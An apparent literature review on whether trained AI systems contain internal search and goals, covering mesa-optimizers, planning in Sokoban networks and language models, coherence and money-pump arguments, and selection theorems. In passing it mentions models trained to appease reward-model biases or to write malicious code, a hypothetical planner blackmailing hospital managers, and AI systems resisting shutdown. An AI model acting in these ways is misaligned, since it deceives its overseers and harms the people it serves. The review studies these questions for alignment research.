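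The mesa-optimizer criterion works only to the extent that "search" and "explicitly represented" have clear meanings. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general, precise definition of an optimizer exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, considers "internal search" too vague for formal work and suggests substitutes. One is to look for significant inference during deployment, on the assumption that a mesa-optimizer must do some planning. Another is to look for an explicit representation of goals, since a system that competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations presumably needs a compact representation of that goal and not just a policy for each situation. Demski does not know whether either substitute would identify every dangerous system.

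### The cost of a goal slot

Belrose and Pope's first objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is that training is unlikely to produce networks of this kind. They argue against a picture in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving goals, so that changing the goal would immediately redirect the engine. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that such flexibility is inefficient. The engine would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might matter for another, and it could not take shortcuts that work for only one task. In practice, training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules.

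This is a good argument against a fully general engine, but the 2019 definition doesn't require one. A network could search for routes through mazes, score them by whether they reach the exit, and be useless for any other goal.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why some search might be cheaper than the alternative. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy, and that producing a network able to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x). The optimization that goes into each situation is then

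(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for example, that P = 1,000 bits and that training must use 200 of them to produce a network able to do 10 bits of search. If there are 10 kinds of situation, training can give each one 100 bits by tuning rules of thumb directly, but only 80 + 10 = 90 bits with search. If there are 1,000 kinds, each one gets 1 bit from rules of thumb alone and 0.8 + 10 = 10.8 bits with search. In this example, search becomes worthwhile once there are more than 20 kinds of situation.

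Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that the amount of optimization needed to produce a searching network doesn't depend on N. The model also leaves out whether training can produce such a network. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no more useful than none. So the model gives a reason to expect search in varied environments, but doesn't show that any particular network has learned it.

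### The hospital planner

In their second objection, Belrose and Pope allow that a network might contain an inner objective, but deny that we could infer from this what the system pursues. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation, passes each plan to a classifier that estimates the odds of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. This system searches a set of options and scores them on an internal objective.

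If N is 1, the classifier makes no difference. If N is 20, the system will mostly produce ordinary plans with the riskier ones removed, so its behaviour depends heavily on what the language model tends to propose. If N is enormous, the system will find plans that the classifier wrongly rates as good, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope think even this system would not blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, because the classifier learned from past medical plans and would rate a plan full of checking and cleaning as safer than one that mentions blackmail. They accept that a real inner optimizer would be more sophisticated, but expect any additional biases in its search to separate its behaviour further from its inner objective.

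The example refutes a claim that Hubinger and colleagues come close to making, that the mesa-objective alone determines the behavioural objective. The behavioural objective also depends on which options the search considers and how thorough it is. The mesa-objective still matters, though. At large N, nobody could predict the endless cleaning without knowing about the classifier, and the plan does score very low on it. The label "avoid lawsuits" is inaccurate because it describes what the classifier's designers hoped it would measure. Whether a search would select a scheming plan depends on what the learned objective responds to, which we can't infer for other systems from the hospital example.

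Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient. It may not be necessary, since AlphaGo's policy network plays to win without looking ahead, and the hospital planner is a reason to doubt that it is sufficient.

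### Planning in a Sokoban network

The best evidence of learned search comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are model-free, meaning their designers gave them no model of the game's rules or planning procedure. They are also recurrent, so they can carry information from one round of computation to the next, and they do three rounds before each move.

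Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required evidence that such a network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict for each square whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

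To test whether the network used these plans, they built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and altered the activations to favour the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random alterations of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to change a box's route in the same way, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

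This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the decoded plan first followed a blocked or worse route and then changed. Bush and colleagues did not isolate an objective that scored the plans.

In earlier related work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a network's internal plan to predict its actions about 50 steps in advance (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

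Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the algorithm. The network keeps its plan in "path channels", grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Small sets of weights, applied identically across the board, extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

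When the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 path channels, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable.

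Dennett's answer to the regress requires this kind of breakdown into parts that can't plan on their own. Here the parts are weights that extend a line by one square, and together they produce a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They make a very good case that it has a search space and a search process. As evidence of an objective, they point to the numbers in the path channels, which resemble estimates of how good each move is. But those numbers are also the plan, so no separate component scores finished plans. The path channels also contain no penalty for length, although training subtracted 0.1 points for every step and the network appears to favor short routes. It usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects box and target sooner and then wins out over the longer one. Knowing this, the researchers made it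 take the longer of two paths. Someone watching ordinary games would therefore have credited the network with the objective of finding short routes, which no score inside it represents. Whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

### Planning ahead in language models

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that features (patterns of activation for recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. In 25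 other poems, they inserted features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* draws a definition from this example. A model plans if it represents a future word early and this representation influences all the words leading up to it. This is a reasonable definition of planning, but it is weaker than the mesa-optimizer criterion. "Rabbit" and "habit" may be a very small search space. The Anthropic analysis shows that features for the rhyming sound activate both words, but it doesn't identify a step at which the model scores them against an objective.

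It is also unclear how many models plan their rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that steering a model's activations could change its rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. They then used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another, to test whether the models relied on this information. Only Gemma-3-27B did. In the others, patching at the line break had almost no causal effect, and the models kept using the word they had to rhyme with. The two results may be compatible, since steering can show that a model would respond to a signal at some point without showing that it normally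 uses one there. Ma and Rui's result suggests that a successful probe should not be treated as evidence of a plan.

The same caution applies to language models that act as agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers had GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids to a goal square. They could use its activations to decode a rough map, including the goal's location, and plans several moves long. A planner would need such a map, but a map that marks the goal does not establish that the model scores plans by whether they reach it. The model's behaviour also did not fit a single clean objective. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

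Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to reading a model's aims. Its method lists the words that a model's internal state disposes it to say, whether or not it says them. The list included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to appease the biases of the reward models that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code. These words are evidence about what the models were doing, but a word can be active without being the standard the model uses to choose. To locate an objective, researchers would have to find what scores the options, change it, and show that the same search then selects different options. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident about their Sokoban network but consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal at all.

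## Coherence and selection arguments for agent-like structure

One can also defend agent-level descriptions by arguing that any capable enough system will come to fit them. According to coherence arguments, a system that avoids needless losses must act as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If these arguments worked, we could predict that advanced AI systems will behave like agents with goals before building or inspecting them.

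### The money pump

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the system pays 1 each time. It now has A again and is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat this until the system runs out of money.

A system that foresaw the series of swaps might refuse the first one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter standard in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

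Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the four conditions of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem is about preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

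For example, suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If we give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, B must have a utility of 0.5. These numbers summarise the system's choices, but the system doesn't have to contain them, because a table listing its choice for every pair of options would produce the same behaviour. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, we would learn about a system's behavioural objective from a successful coherence argument, but not about a mesa-objective.

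### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that coherence does not even imply goal-directed behaviour. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he argues that all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

The first premise is true because a utility function can score entire histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks the resulting history above all others. Even an agent that loses 3 to the money pump may be coherent, if it values trading in circles at least that much.

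Shah thinks the argument needs a further assumption, such as that there is a resource the system does not value for its own sake. If a system wants money only for what it can buy, paying 3 to end up where it started is a loss by its own standards.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but for a weaker conclusion than the original one, namely that there is a force pushing systems towards goal-directed behaviour, which doesn't guarantee that they get there.

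Training is one plausible source of pressure towards goal-directedness. Developers usually reward AI systems for results, such as a solved problem, and a system that goes round in circles scores badly. A system could logically prefer going round in circles, but training would tend to remove that preference. This is a good reason to expect some goal-directedness, but it depends on how people train AI systems, which the coherence theorems don't cover.

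### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects instead that none of the theorems AI safety researchers cite shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk making dominated choices. A choice is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

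The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions that may be false. Thornley focuses on one of these, completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign the egg and the album equal utility, and the egg with the dollar would then have higher utility than the album.

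Such agents can be money-pumped too. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent may swap A for B and then B for A−, since neither swap gives it something it likes less than what it has. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

Thornley answers that an agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A− and keep B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can take its own later choices into account. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent either.

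The proviso about transitivity may be hard to meet. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers the principle that one shouldn't prefer option A to option B if B never does worse than A. He argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. If he is right, an agent that relies on Thornley's policy has to give up the principle, even though it sounds very reasonable.

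### Committees and markets

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had earlier described systems that have preferential gaps and yet resist money pumps. In the main example of *Why Subagents?* (2019), a two-member committee chooses a pizza, and either member can veto a change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee keeps whichever of the two it has, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades, but no utility function over toppings describes its choices.

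Wentworth pointed out that a financial market is hard to exploit, but its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which can differ between two markets with the same prices. He argued that a committee of utility maximisers can represent any consistent set of preferences over a finite number of options, and suggested that committees may be a better model of humans than single maximisers.

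Four years later he changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the members of such a committee can do better by signing a contract. Suppose John ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third, while David ranks anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom third. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, which would benefit them both. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that each will give up his veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

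Contracts like this fill the gaps in the committee's preferences, so the new argument implies that incomplete preferences are unstable in any system that can bind itself in advance. This matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

*Why Not Subagents?* lists several problems with its own argument. John and David must expect the same offers, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. They also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. And the argument only covers systems that reject every trade any member dislikes at the time, which is not Thornley's policy. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect pressure towards complete preferences, but doesn't show that every capable system will have them.

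Economists have studied the related question of when a single "representative agent" can stand in for a population. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that an agent who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions on individual utility functions. Wentworth replies to economists that if a market has no representative agent, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

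### From rationality to selection

Wentworth's research programme, *Selection Theorems* (2021), treats coherence theorems as one example of a larger class. A selection theorem describes which kinds of agent will be favoured in some broad class of environments by a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit. Agents that waste resources will tend to disappear if a better strategy is available and the selection process can find it, so the argument does not depend on whether an agent ought to avoid dominated choices.

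The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting, illustrates the difference. Suppose a gambler can bet any part of their wealth, at even odds, on a coin that they will call correctly 60% of the time. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of surviving ten bets is only 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The Kelly criterion instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Here that means betting 20% of it each time, and wealth then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. After many bets, gamblers who behave as if they care about the logarithm of their wealth will almost certainly be richer than the others, though this doesn't imply that anyone should care about it.

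Wentworth wants such theorems to establish an agent's "type signature". In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it gives, so "add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same one. For an agent, Wentworth asks what its main components are and how to represent them mathematically, what passes between them and the environment, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. In the coherence theorems, the components are a utility function and a probability distribution, the inputs are observations, and the outputs are bets. The components relate to the physical system only in that the behaviour matches.

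*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) describes two cleaning robots. The first prefers a polished floor until it has polished it, then prefers it unpolished, so it keeps applying and removing polish. If someone holds a photograph of another room in front of its camera, it behaves as though it were in that room. The second robot has stable preferences and remembers where it is, so it tries to see around the photograph. A developer who keeps the better prototype each time will end up with robots like the second one, even without requiring a stable goal or a memory.

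The existing theorems need strong assumptions to reach such conclusions. Coherence theorems assume a measurable resource and treat actions as bets made with it. *Understanding Selection Theorems* notes that reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful label and not a basic physical quantity, and that a better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it. Many coherence theorems also assume that the agent has no internal state, which is false of humans and of many trained networks. Wentworth considers these flaws serious, and lists whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal architecture as an open question.

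The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, has a different problem, which is that it proves less than people usually take it to prove. It shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible will follow a deterministic policy. People usually summarize it as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but the deterministic policy may be to do the same thing in every situation, which people would not normally call a model. Wentworth repaired the theorem by considering a regulator that must store information now and use it later for many different tasks. If the regulator stores no more than it needs, that information is equivalent to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of the system.

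### World models from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that receives a goal and acts in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other, and the environment's rules don't change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

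The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ measures regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible performance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with

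error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent (δ = 0.9), the error is still at most 0.10 at depth 501.

To extract these estimates, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button in a certain room opens a door. The agent has to return to the room and press the button 50 times, and it can succeed in one of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's choice of action reveals which one it is aiming for. When r is 0, a good agent will aim for "more than r". As r increases, it eventually switches to "at most r". If it switches at about 15, the door must open about 30% of the time. An agent that makes mistakes switches at a less exact point, which is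 why the error grows with δ.

They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

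Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals on its next step, its policy reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities, even if the policy is optimal. Such an agent needs to pick the action most likely to work, and that action is the same whether the chances are 90% against 10% or 51% against 49%. Only goals that take several steps require a world model, meaning enough information to predict how the environment responds to actions.

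### Average performance and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to agents that perform well only on average and whose policies are partly random. His proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. If one side of a bet has an 80% chance of winning, the agent can win at most 80% of the time. If it picks the less likely side one time in ten, it wins 74% of the time, 7.5% below the best possible rate. So an agent with low average regret can't often pick the less likely side, unless the bet is close to a coin flip.

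Nayebi also answers a question that Richens and colleagues left open about environments the agent can only partly observe. Suppose a robot has seen someone either lock or unlock a door that it can no longer see. Its current view is the same in both cases, but it should bet differently on whether the door will open. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, it must do badly in at least one. Low regret on such bets therefore requires a memory that preserves the distinctions the bets depend on.

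We can recover only some things from the agent's choices. Even a perfect agent makes the same yes-or-no bet on an event whether it should be 60% or 90% confident, so the bet doesn't distinguish the two. To distinguish them, one has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning, and see where it switches. The transition probabilities also don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. And an agent needn't track differences that its tasks never test.

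### A world model is not a goal

Both results derive world models from agents that receive their goals as an input. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method works out a world model from a policy and a goal, so it can't be used to find out whether a system has a goal that nobody gave it, which is the main worry about mesa-optimizers.

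The results also don't show that the agent contains a separate module for its world model. In the door example, the experimenter calculates the 30% from the agent's choices, and the network may not store that number anywhere. The information must be in the network in some form, since the network's activations produce its policy, but Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Nayebi derives what he calls "informational modularity" for agents that face separate groups of tasks. This result requires the agent's memory to keep the distinctions that each group needs, but not to keep them in separate places. Evidence of planning still has to come from experiments on the network itself, like those on the Sokoban players.

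Even so, the results answer part of the homunculus objection. If an agent does well enough at long tasks, its policy must in a precise sense contain the information that the door usually stays shut, whatever its architecture. A critic therefore can't dismiss "it knows the door usually stays shut" as only a convenient description of the agent's behaviour.

### Coherence in language models

Experiments can test how coherent current language models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words. Larger models' choices contained fewer cycles and better fit a single utility function. This is what one would expect if systems tend to become more coherent as they become more capable.

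However, the models had to pick one option from each pair, and a forced choice can hide a preferential gap. A better test would be to slightly improve one option and check whether the model's choice changes, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album. Consistent answers to questions about preferences also don't show that a model acts on those preferences in other tasks.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at models' mistakes instead. It separates errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary when it attempts the same task again, and defines incoherence as the share of error that varies. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

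The two findings are compatible. A system can have stable preferences and still make inconsistent mistakes on hard tasks. A system that makes the same mistake every time may have a bad habit rather than an unintended goal. But the second finding gives us reason to doubt that scale alone will produce systems whose failures all serve a single aim.
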